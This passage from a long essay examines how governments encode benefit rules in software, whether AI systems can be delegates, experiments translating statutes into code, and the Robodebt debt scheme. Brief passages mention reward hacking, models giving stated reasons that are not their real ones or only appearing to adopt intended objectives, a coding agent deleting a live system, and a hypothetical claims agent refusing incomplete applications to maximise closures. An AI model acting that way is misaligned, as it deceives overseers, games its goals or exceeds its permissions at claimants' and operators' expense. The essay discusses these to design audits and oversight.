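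One reason is that code is harder to depart from than written guidance. Dutch officials have to ask in every case whether to apply policy guidance, although Bovens and Zouridis accept that it restrains them in practice. As Schartum puts it, officials may follow a circular or ignore it, but "machines do not disobey or forget". An agency can still depart from its code to some extent, because people can appeal and staff can find ways around the system. But caseworkers in Colorado had to enter fictitious data to avoid faulty rules and reach the right result, whereas an official who departs from a manual can do so openly and give reasons.

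Code is also harder to read. A claimant's lawyer can read a manual, but few people can read thousands of lines of code. An agency can help by publishing its main interpretations in plain language, though with some loss of precision, or by releasing the code so that interest groups can hire experts to examine it. But the Texas attorney general let one agency withhold the design of its benefits system on the ground that releasing it would reveal confidential client information, which Citron disputes. Newer systems may leave less to publish. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one US state agency claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules.

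Finally, a change in code can apply to every case at once. Ministries usually write circulars after problems have come up, and staff in different offices may read them differently. A programmer chooses one interpretation before anyone has seen how it works. If it is right, people in the same position get the same answer, which the old Dutch grants office could not promise. If it is wrong, every office makes the same mistake, so the agency has no better results to compare with and may not notice until claimants complain.

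## The case that the system is a delegate

Supporters of the encoded-policy view look for policy in what designers write down. This suits a hand-coded benefits program, but the designers of statistical models and language-model systems leave part of the policy to the system. On the delegate view, an agency that uses such a system hands over part of its power to decide, much as a legislature does when it creates a regulator, and should follow similar rules.

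People who describe software as a delegate may be making any of three claims. Some claim that a computer system can be an agent without being conscious. Others claim only that governments should limit the power they give a system, require reasons for how it is used, and provide for review, as they do with a regulator. A few would give some systems a legal status of their own. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

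### Agency without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposed three tests for an agent. It must be interactive (its state changes in response to a stimulus), autonomous (its state can also change without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). The tests do not mention consciousness, feelings or free will. Whether a system passes depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Suppose a fraud-detection model retrains itself every night. A caseworker who sees only its scores would find it adaptable, but an engineer who can see the training program would not, because a fixed procedure produces every change.

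Many government systems fail even these undemanding tests. A program that calculates a benefit from a formula can't change the formula, and a risk score with fixed weights stops adapting when its training ends. The case is stronger for a language-model agent that revises its plan when a search finds nothing.

Floridi and Sanders separate doing wrong from being responsible for it. They treat morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure, so an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. On this account, which they call "mind-less morality", a program could wrong a claimant even though blaming it would make no sense. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi later argued that language models do statistically what people do by grasping meaning. Moritz College of Law's lecture summary *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*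 reports his advice to stop debating whether AI really thinks and to ask what kind of agents these systems are.

Critics think these three tests are too easy to pass. *From AI to Octopi and Back* points out that an octopus's tentacles pass them all, although a tentacle is not an agent in its own right. The same could be true of a benefits system that responds and adapts but serves only the department's purposes. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes reserving the word "agent" for entities that things can be "up to". Wong (2025) complains that the literature, including Floridi's work, assumes that artificial systems can act and does not ask whether artificial agency is possible.

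In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that we should take the idea of an artificial agent literally. List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A language-model agent handling a claim might hold a record that a payslip is missing, have the goal of completing the file, and be able to email the claimant. List's argument draws on how we explain organisations. Economists explain what a firm does by its aims and beliefs, and some scholars of international relations treat states the same way. List argues that if we can't explain an entity's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one. List also suggests that companies and states are a kind of artificial intelligence made up of people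 instead of electronics.

This argument applies only to some systems. Reading a hand-written program's code shows what it will do, so describing its "goals" adds nothing. List accepts that weaker systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. But nobody can work out a language-model agent's next step by reading its code, so knowing its goal may be the most practical way to predict what it will do.

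List adds that an agent is responsible only if it can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, has the information to do so, and controls its choices. Animals cannot make such judgements. Some companies can, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge what they do by giving reasons. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks it should have held the company itself responsible. Public bodies can be culpable in the same way, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, which gives the example of the British state and its health service knowingly giving patients contaminated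 blood products.

The comparison with companies fails here because a company consists of people who can understand a complaint, and it has assets that a court can take. List replies that a machine might respond to reasons by some other mechanism, but doesn't claim that any existing system does. List's test is whether reasons change what a system does, which is harder to judge now that language models discuss reasons fluently. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over full responsibility, is fit to answer for its actions. For today's government software, a person or an organisation would have to answer.

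### Legal personhood

Companies need some legal rights to do their work, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. List suggests that AI systems might one day need a similar status for some of their functions, and the European Parliament raised a similar idea with "electronic persons". This kind of legal personhood is a practical device and does not imply that anyone should care about the system for its own sake.

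The case for applying the rules of delegation to software doesn't depend on legal personhood, and the writers who have developed that case most fully don't ask for it. A benefits system doesn't need legal personhood, because the department can already make contracts and appear in court.

### Borrowing the rules for regulators

Legislatures have long given power to bodies they don't fully understand. Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that the law governing US regulatory agencies offers a model for deciding what to hand over to AI. An agency usually knows more about its field than the legislators who created it or the judges who review it. It can also drift from its purpose, for example when the industry it regulates gains too much influence over it. Advanced AI systems pose both problems, since users may not understand a system's decisions or know whether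 it serves their interests.

American law limits what Congress can delegate to agencies. A statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on major questions Congress must be extremely explicit. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, with some choices, such as setting critical risk thresholds or the rules for autonomous weapons, reserved for people or for AI under close human direction. For benefits, this might mean a department could let a system decide the order in which staff examine claims, but would need explicit legislation before letting it refuse one.

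Procedure makes up for some of what overseers don't understand. A judge who can't tell whether an air quality standard is right can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence. The agency must also give its real reasons, not a justification it invented afterwards. Notice and comment often gives an agency local knowledge it lacks. Caputo would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider public comments and answer them.

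Caputo gives three examples, all from the governance of AI. An AI system could propose the threshold at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would decide whether to accept it. It could divide a limited budget for red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave), if it explained its choices and people approved large changes. And rules modelled on those for public benefits could govern how companies allocate computing power among users. In most of these cases a company is delegating, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. The analysis doesn't show that the same rules would work in a welfare office, although welfare offices already operate under many of them.

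The duty to give true reasons is the hardest to carry over, because a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Caputo's later article, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), recommends checking every citation against the official record and testing the stated reason against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If a system attributes a refusal to a claimant's savings, for example, an auditor can lower the savings figure and see whether the answer changes.

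### An agent with nothing to lose

The comparison with regulators rests on what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent model. A principal, such as a legislature or a manager, gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. The principal can't watch everything, so it monitors some of the work and attaches rewards and penalties to what it finds. Suppose a caseworker could save herself effort worth $300 by approving a batch of claims unread. If her manager catches her with probability p, and the penalty costs her L dollars, she has a financial reason to read them when

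p × L > 300

With a 10% chance of detection and a $5,000 penalty, her expected loss is $500, so the model predicts that she will read the claims. If the manager checks half as often, the expected loss falls to $250 and the model predicts that she won't.

This calculation assumes an agent who values her pay, fears dismissal and could lose money in a lawsuit. Software has no salary, career or savings, so L has no natural value. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use this point in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* to argue that AI systems can't be responsible members of a public body. People have a lasting aversion to losing status, income or liberty, and their colleagues broadly share it. Developers can easily build a system that responds to incentives, but they, an operator or a hostile hacker can just as easily remove the response. Floridi and Sanders had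 suggested that people could censure a misbehaving program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is ordinary maintenance, and that it no more holds the program responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

The other assumptions of the model still hold. Officials often don't know how a system reaches its answers, and its behaviour can diverge from what they want. In reward hacking, for example, a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. A department that replaces staff with software therefore still has the problem the model describes, but no longer has the usual remedy.

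That remedy does work on the company that supplies the software, because the company wants to be paid, fears losing the contract and can be sued. The supplier may also know far more about the system than the department does, and it has its own interests. Caputo (2026) warns that vendors may resist audits by claiming trade secrets, or design their products to make switching expensive, and recommends contracts that guarantee audit rights and portability. When a department buys its system, the supplier fits the economists' definition of an agent better than the software does.

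### Neither a tool nor a member of staff

Bryson argued in 2010 that robots are servants that people own. The 2025 paper with Schmitz modifies that position by denying that officials' use of AI is generally "simply" tool use. A tool has a set purpose and gets its meaning from a person who applies it to a problem. But a few large companies now supply general-purpose systems that can carry out a chain of actions without a person prompting each one, and that become part of many different processes in an office. Schmitz and Bryson still insist that all responsibility must stay with people, or at least with legal entities such as companies.

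They reconcile the two claims by comparing AI to the structure of a bureaucracy. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they describe a public body as a network of people who ultimately answer to elected politicians. Procedures, records and chains of command shape what those people can do, but a filing system isn't held responsible for a bad decision. AI can be part of this structure, as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of the organisation, as long as it doesn't choose the organisation's goals or decide between contested policies.

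Three rules follow. A public body must keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. Its staff must be able to verify that the system's output is correct and appropriate. It should introduce AI only where this doesn't damage either of its two purposes, which are carrying out legislation faithfully and providing long-term stability. The second purpose depends partly on staff who disagree with one another, question instructions and report wrongdoing. Software that handles every case the same way could carry out a new government's orders more quickly, including orders that officials ought to resist.

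The rule on verification is harder to meet than it seems. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check a system without understanding its mechanism, and give the example of a program that highlights disputed points in two documents. An official can read both documents and see whether the program found the right points. But an official who receives a risk score of 17 for a family in Allegheny County can't check it this way, because no document contains the right score. The county can only compare many scores with what later happened, and its own interventions will have changed some of those outcomes. Schmitz and Bryson allow for verification within a stated range of certainty, but that is a weak basis for holding an official responsible for what happens to one family.

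Their account also limits the comparison with delegates. A delegate in a public body normally has to answer for what it does, and they deny that software can. They would still support many of the controls Caputo proposes, but as ways to design an institution properly rather than as terms for an artificial official.

### Checking instead of punishing

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026) reads this as part of a wider attempt by the Court to make government easier to understand and to make someone answerable for it. The threat of dismissal has no effect on software, but Caputo argues that software may allow a better means of control, because overseers could examine it more closely than they can examine staff.

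The article starts from a dilemma that Caputo dates to the regulation of railways in 1887. Governments need experts to deal with complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public can't easily judge the experts' work. Judges therefore came to check procedure instead of substance, and the procedures multiplied. A recent revision of the national limit for fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, and the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

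Caputo proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI, and thinks they could work with current technology. First, an agency would keep a dossier on each system it uses in an official action, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Second, a "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that in effect amend the rule the system applies, and the agency would have to follow a new procedure for them. This would address much of Citron's complaint about rules that change inside the code. Third, judges would check that the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise as such.

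The claim that AI may be easier to verify than staff is more speculative, as Caputo says. A claims examiner who refuses a disability application may not know what influenced her, and psychologists have found that people often misreport the causes of their own judgements. Her written explanation may therefore not give the real reasons for her decision. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, might one day reveal whether a model actually considered a piece of evidence. Training methods can also shape a system's objectives more directly than pay and promotion shape a person's. And because running another copy of a model is cheap, a second AI system could check every decision, while human reviewers can only check a sample.

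Caputo concedes that interpretability has so far given limited insight into large models and that training can fail, for example when a model only appears to adopt the objective its developers intended. Another difficulty is that an AI auditor might share the blind spots of the system it checks, especially if both come from the same supplier. And a department can't verify that a system pursues a statute's objectives until someone has decided what the statute means. Caputo treats benefits decisions as the application of "relatively determinate criteria", but Schartum's examples of "week" and "partner" show how much a project team may have to decide first. Even a perfectly aligned system would be applying the team's interpretation of the statute.

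Caputo also states what would prove the proposal wrong, which is unusual in this debate. The proposal works only if oversight becomes cheaper relative to the complexity of what it covers. A $1 million audit, for example, costs $10 per decision if it covers 100,000 decisions, but $1 if it remains valid for a million. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in proportion to the models' complexity, the dossier will only add paperwork. Frequent updates could cause the same problem, since an audit of last month's model may reveal little about this month's, and the proposed trigger would require new procedures after each important change.

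### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Critics of the delegate view worry that calling systems agents will help people avoid blame. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces the danger to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without supervision, while philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant use it for a rational being that can give itself moral law, which means acting on principles it has considered and endorsed. Someone could argue that a system was autonomous because it ran without supervision, that autonomous beings answer for their own choices, and that the failure was therefore the system's own. Each premise is plausible, but only because the first uses the engineering sense of the word and the second uses the moral one.

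Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a similar tension over the word "agent", which AI researchers often use without implying subjectivity or any strong form of moral responsibility. The tension also appears in Medsker and Virmani, who credit Floridi with a distinction between moral agents, who can be held responsible, and moral patients, who can only be harmed, and conclude that current AI systems are at most patients. But Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that a system can be a moral agent without being responsible for anything.

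Medsker and Virmani are right that "the system acted autonomously" explains very little, because people chose its training, its permissions and where to use it. But blaming a person can also be a way to avoid scrutiny. In one of their examples, an Amazon coding agent deleted a live system and the company blamed the engineer who had given it too much access.

The engineering sense of autonomy can be useful in law if it is kept separate from the moral sense. British law on self-driving vehicles protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives itself, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answer for it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents on the same principle. As users lose control, liability moves towards developers, and never to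 the system. The scheme is a poor fit for a public body, because the body chooses how much control to give up and shouldn't escape its duties to claimants by choosing a more autonomous product.

### Whether the rules need an agent

The rules of delegation work even if software isn't an agent in any sense. Limits on what a department may delegate apply to the officials who delegate it. The department must give reasons for the decision, and a court or tribunal reviews it. These rules could all apply to the Arkansas formula for home care, which has no goals and makes no plans. A supporter of the tool view could accept them all and still believe that people make all the decisions.

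Functional agency matters more when a department decides what its limits on a system should cover. A department can usually control a formula through its inputs, calculation and result. A system that chooses its own steps also needs limits on those steps, such as which records it may search, whom it may contact and whether it may stop a payment without approval. *What rules?*, an article on the governance of artificial agents, uses for this purpose a standard list from computer science that covers the agent's measure of good performance, its environment, its means of acting and its sources of information.

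The goal a department gives an agent can matter as much as any legal limit. If the agent is told to close as many claims as possible, it may refuse incomplete applications because that is quicker than asking for the missing documents. Each refusal could be lawful, and the code would contain no rule against people who forget a payslip. To prevent this, the department would have to treat the choice of goal as a policy decision and monitor how the agent pursues it.

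## Whether a rule can be put into code unchanged

The tool view gains support if programmers can carry a rule from a statute into software unchanged, and the encoded-policy view does if they have to choose between versions of the rule. Researchers have tested this by giving the same law to several people, or several language models, and comparing the programs they write.

### One sentence, two programs

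Suppose a statute grants an allowance to anyone who "is caring for a child or is unemployed and has made reasonable efforts to find work". Two competent programmers could encode it differently, counting job applications over the past four weeks:

Program A: pay if (carer or unemployed) and applications ≥ 8

Program B: pay if carer or (unemployed and applications ≥ half of the suitable local vacancies)

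The programs group the conditions differently, and they also disagree about what counts as reasonable. These three claimants would get different answers:

| Claimant | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mother of a toddler, no applications | Refuses | Pays |
| Unemployed man in a small town, 6 applications, 8 suitable vacancies | Refuses | Pays |
| Unemployed woman in a city, 10 applications, 200 suitable vacancies | Pays | Refuses |

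Neither program has a bug, and neither is always more generous. A programmer could choose between them by accident. In Python, JavaScript and most other common languages, "and" takes priority over "or", so copying the sentence into code without adding brackets would produce Program B's grouping.

Drafters can make the grouping clear by numbering the conditions or repeating a few words, and a court might settle it from the statute's purpose. Drafters can't make "reasonable" precise in the same way, because that would change the law. A requirement of "eight applications" would be clearer, but it would exclude the man in the small town however hard he had tried.

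### Open texture

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this feature of language "open texture". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that every general term has clear and doubtful cases, and that better drafting can reduce the doubtful ones but never eliminate them. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined. When a toy car appears, someone has to weigh children's enjoyment against peace in the park for the first time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) summarises Hart's argument as being that judges need some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in all future circumstances.

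A programmer has to decide how a program will handle a term like "reasonable efforts" before any case arises. The programmer can write a threshold, ask claimants whether their own efforts were reasonable, or send the question to an official. Only the threshold automates the whole decision, but it turns a standard into a rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the legal economist Louis Kaplow on the difference. Rules cost more to make because lawmakers must settle their content in advance, while standards cost more to predict and enforce because someone has to settle their content later. A legislature that writes "reasonable efforts" has chosen a standard, and a programmer who replaces it with a number reverses that choice, even if the number is sensible.

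Defenders of the tool view can reply that much of tax and benefits law consists of defined terms and arithmetic. Some evidence supports them. Bae (2026) reports in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that programmers who encoded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language designed for law, matched the results of the official simulator. But arithmetic doesn't guarantee a single answer. Bae also cites work on Italy's electoral law in which applying competing readings to the 2022 election data changed which deputies were elected.

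### People as translators

Some legal scholars recommend automating only determinate law, where officials have little room to reach different answers, and putting a lawyer on the development team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested both suggestions. They gave 15 teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts a person still owes after bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team built a website that asks debtors about their circumstances and tells them whether the extract applies. The teams had up to five hours, and all finished early.

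Under settled law, each debt on the list counts separately, so someone who owes child support and has a student loan needs an answer about both. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice, one from each type of team. Several computer scientists thought the list allowed people to escape a debt for fraud by taking out a student loan. One of them said this "doesn't seem right" but took it to be the correct reading, and multiple teams built the loophole into their tools. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so the user never heard about possible relief from a student loan.

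The law students generally understood the list, but the code often didn't reflect what they knew. Their outlines or flowcharts left out where a path ended or what to do about several debts, so their partners guessed. The computer scientists then followed the outline even when the law student later corrected it aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The mixed team that succeeded worked more closely together. Its law student learned how the program's files fitted together and wrote instructions in a form close to code, while the computer scientist asked questions about the court cases.

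The extract also contains a vague exception. Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would impose "undue hardship on the debtor and the debtor's dependents". A programmer who read "and" literally might require hardship for both, which would exclude everyone without dependants. Most federal appeals courts apply the Brunner test, under which debtors must show that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two circuits use a more lenient test based on all the circumstances.

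None of the teams without a law student noticed that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception, so its tool treated every student loan as permanent. All the law students saw the problem. One refused to automate the question and told users to consult a lawyer. The other five tightened the courts' tests so that a computer could apply them. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

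This last result is better evidence for the encoded-policy view than the number of bugs is. More careful programmers could have avoided the mistakes about the list. But the law students knew what the courts had said and still wrote a harsher standard, because a clear limit was easier to encode. A debtor would then face a stricter rule than judges apply, one that no legislature or court had adopted.

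The participants were students working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to commercial projects with large budgets and long timelines. Such a project should at least get the structure of a short list right. But money and professional staff don't guarantee correct code, as Colorado's benefits system showed. An agency also can't rely on programmers to recognize their own mistakes. Of the 19 computer scientists in the experiment, 15 would have let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students would.

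Legal training doesn't remove the differences between coders either. In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a formal language for obligations, permissions and exceptions. In the first week they worked separately on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting, and their code was 4.27% similar on average. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key legal terms. They then separately encoded provisions on what copyright covers and what infringes it, and the similarity rose to 57.64%.

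The first figure overstates the disagreement, because two people can give the same concept different names and still write programs that behave identically. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that in the first week, when the comparison allowed for differences in wording, the coders agreed on about half of the terms but only 3% of the rules. The improvement in the second week is also hard to interpret, because the provisions were different and may have been easier to encode. Even if the meeting explains the whole improvement, it helped partly by settling what the terms meant, so the coders' agreement with one another doesn't show that their code matches the statute.

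Witt and colleagues want teams to check their code for technical errors and for whether it matches the meaning a court would give the legal text. They accept that some difficulties, such as uncertainty about the facts of future cases, cannot be solved in advance. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers increasingly question the older assumption that coders can translate law literally.

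### Language models as translators

Language models can draft code much faster than Escher's teams, but their accuracy depends heavily on the source material they are given. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes tests in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, filled in a template of the food stamp rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. With only its training to draw on, the model got all the income and asset limits wrong, though it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. With excerpts from official policy documents, it got everything right except a few categories, such as deductions in Pennsylvania.

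GPT-4o was much worse at writing a whole program. The researchers gave it Georgia's rules on which food stamp applicants must register for work. Its best attempt, which followed detailed instructions, was only partly correct. Splitting the task into a summary, an outline and then the code produced a worse result, because each step lost information. For example, the outline exempted every carer, although the rule exempts only people who care for a young child or someone who is incapacitated. The final program didn't run. Escher's mixed teams had a similar problem with their outlines.

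Newer models do better. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from the same policy sentence in five runs. All five final versions passed six hidden test cases, although two first needed a fix for the same syntax error. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models did much better when they had to encode both tax statutes and the facts of a case.

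Some reported scores measure much less than legal accuracy. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), researchers used GPT-4.1 to encode French tax law in Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. This score shows how much of the code the computer could read, but code that meets this standard can still misstate the law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a model from January 2024 translated several short statements into code, and that three of the translations ran and looked plausible but had the wrong meaning. The errors came to light only during the preparation of the paper.

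Even good models may encode the same law differently. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models encode ten provisions of EU law, such as the conditions for processing personal data. Each model produced a tree of yes-or-no conditions linked by "and", "or" and their negations. Another model matched conditions that meant the same thing, and a logic solver then searched for cases that two trees would decide differently. It found at least one such case in about half of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare.

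This figure mixes mistakes with legitimate differences, so it is not an error rate. One disagreement came from confusing "and" with "or". Under EU consumer law, a contract term can count as not individually negotiated if the supplier drafted it in advance or can't prove that the parties negotiated it. The Kimi K2.5 model required both conditions, which would deny protection to some consumers. Another disagreement reflected a real legal dispute. Eight models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that infers people's race from their faces for police use. They differed over whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or applies only to lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil society groups also disagree about how to read that exception.

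The models had only the text of each article, without the guidance and case law a lawyer would consult, so these figures may overstate how much expert encodings would differ. But the method misses any error that two models share. For example, Kimi K2.5 and another model both made advance drafting part of the definition of an unnegotiated term, when it is only one way to establish that a term was not negotiated.

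Most other tests compare a model's program with answers by someone who has read the same law, so a program can score well by reproducing that person's interpretation even if it is wrong. Bae avoided this by also using records of what happened in practice. The law determines whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status that brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. Bae encoded the law by hand, had four models encode it too, and compared the programs with 10,901 annual disclosures in which 1,677 listed companies stated their own status.

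Given the relevant provisions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's program 98.9% of the time and with the companies' disclosures 89.0% of the time. Bae's program agreed with the disclosures 89.1% of the time. An agency that tested the model only against its own staff's interpretation would have seen an error rate of about 1% and could have missed most of the problems. However, not all of the 11% disagreement with the disclosures comes from misreading the law. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third pointed to ownership requirements that Bae's program left out, and about a quarter to events before the data began. Some companies may also have stated their status incorrectly.

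A small part of the gap came from one ambiguous sentence in the law. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, it let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until the end of March 2018. The law added that these companies would not count as small or medium-sized under an ordinary three-year grace period. That could mean they couldn't use the grace period while they had the special protection, or that they could never use it. On the first reading, a company that was too large would keep its benefits for another three years, while on the second it would lose them at once.

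Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settled the question. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the disclosures; 130 fitted the stricter reading and 59 the more generous one. Companies could apply the sentence differently for years, but an agency's program would have to apply one reading to every company.

### Publishing law as code

If someone has to choose an interpretation, a government could do so itself, in public and before the law takes effect. In an approach called rules as code, a government publishes the text of a law alongside an official version that computers can execute. Mohun and Roberts (2020) made the case for this approach in *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper. They argue that every agency, company or software supplier that needs a rule in code now has to interpret the text and write its own version, which repeats the work and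 lets the versions diverge. An official version would give them all the same starting point.

Mohun and Roberts want the coding to begin while the law is still a draft. Policy staff, legal drafters and programmers would work together, so that if they tried to encode "or is unemployed and has made reasonable efforts", they would find the problem in time to rewrite the sentence. Ministers could also run the draft on sample households to see who would gain or lose. The proposal covers only some types of rules, and later writers have kept to similar limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker.

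In 2020 Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that used the approach on a large scale, though teams in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Jersey were experimenting with it after early projects in New Zealand and France. According to the Digital Government Hub, no American government agency had made its eligibility code open source by early 2025. Outside groups have done some of the work instead. PolicyEngine, for instance, maintains code that covers several years of US tax rules at a time. Such projects let the public examine a version of the law, but without official status they add to the competing versions that Mohun and Roberts hoped to replace.

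### The objection that code closes the argument

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who led COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, objects to fixing the meaning of law in code at all. She regards the ambiguity of legal language as a protection, because it lets a person challenge the government's reading of a statute in court and lets the court consider facts that the drafters never thought of. Code that carries out its own rule settles the meaning beforehand, which she calls "freezing the future". In her view, such code merges making a rule, applying it and judging disputes about it, which the rule of law keeps separate.

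If the text is the law and the program is only the department's interpretation, the mother whom Program A refuses can argue that the duty to look for work applies only to unemployed people. If the legislature has given the code the same force as the text, the department can answer that the program is the law. The objection is therefore strongest against code with legal force. Mohun and Roberts themselves list the legal status of coded laws, and the correction of errors in them, among the unresolved questions. A government could avoid the worst of the problem by making the text prevail over the code, but officials and judges might still defer to an official program, especially if the drafters wrote both together.

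Advocates of rules as code reply that governments already fix the meaning of law in code, usually in secret. Any benefits department that automates decisions has chosen a grouping and a threshold. Publishing the code doesn't make those choices more rigid, and it lets outsiders look for mistakes. Bae reports, for example, that the programmers who encoded French family benefits in Catala discovered a rule missing from OpenFisca, another public encoding. Vernie and Grabmair suggest that their method could compare encodings written by people, or versions of a statute before and after an amendment. A claimant's adviser could also run a refused case through the official code to find which condition led to the refusal.

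This is a good answer where departments already use hidden code, but it is less convincing for laws that officials still apply case by case. A ministry that expects to publish a law as code has a reason to write thresholds instead of standards, much as the law students did with the poverty line. Publication would let the man in the small town see the eight-application limit that excluded him, but he still wouldn't get the allowance.

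Open code also makes some faults easier to find than others. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, automatic checks found every structural fault the researchers had planted in sets of rules. Such checks can detect a rule that can never apply, but not a well-formed rule that misstates the statute. To find that error, someone has to compare the code with the law, and may have to argue about what the law means.

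Programmers can leave some of that argument open. *Closing the Loop* describes an extension of Catala in which a program can return a definite result, a conflict or a gap. A conflict means the statute is ambiguous and someone needs to interpret it. For the allowance, the program could pay claimants who qualify on both readings, refuse those who qualify on neither, and refer the toddler's mother to an official. But programmers can do this only for ambiguities they have noticed, and on Hart's account some ambiguities will appear only when an unexpected case arrives.

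## What happened when the code and the law differed

In the best-documented failures of automated government, in Australia and Michigan, software applied rules that the law plainly did not contain. Ambiguity in the statutes played little part. The people affected were mostly poor or out of work. Investigators and courts have since established a good deal about who chose the encoded rule, who knew it was wrong, and how long it took to correct.

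### Robodebt

Australian social security payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated debt recovery process, later known as Robodebt, that used average income instead. It spread the income in a person's tax office records evenly over a period and compared the average with the fortnightly income the person had reported at the time. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't supply enough information ended up with a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026) calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

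An example with simplified figures shows what averaging does. A woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on a $500 benefit with no other income. The benefit has a free area of $100, which she can earn each fortnight without losing anything, and a taper of 50 cents, which is the amount she loses for every dollar above that. She earned $26,000 over the year, so her average fortnightly income is

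$26,000 / 26 = $1,000

and a person with that income would lose

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

of the benefit each fortnight. The system concludes that she should have received $50 instead of $500, and alleges a debt of

13 × $450 = $5,850

She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can fail badly for casual workers, even if they never leave the benefit. Under the same rules, a man who earns $2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to no benefit in the first and $500 in the second. On his average income he would get $50 in each, so the system wrongly calculates that he was overpaid $400 every four weeks. Justice Murphy, who approved an earlier settlement, said it should have been "obvious" to the government that many recipients don't have a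 stable income, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

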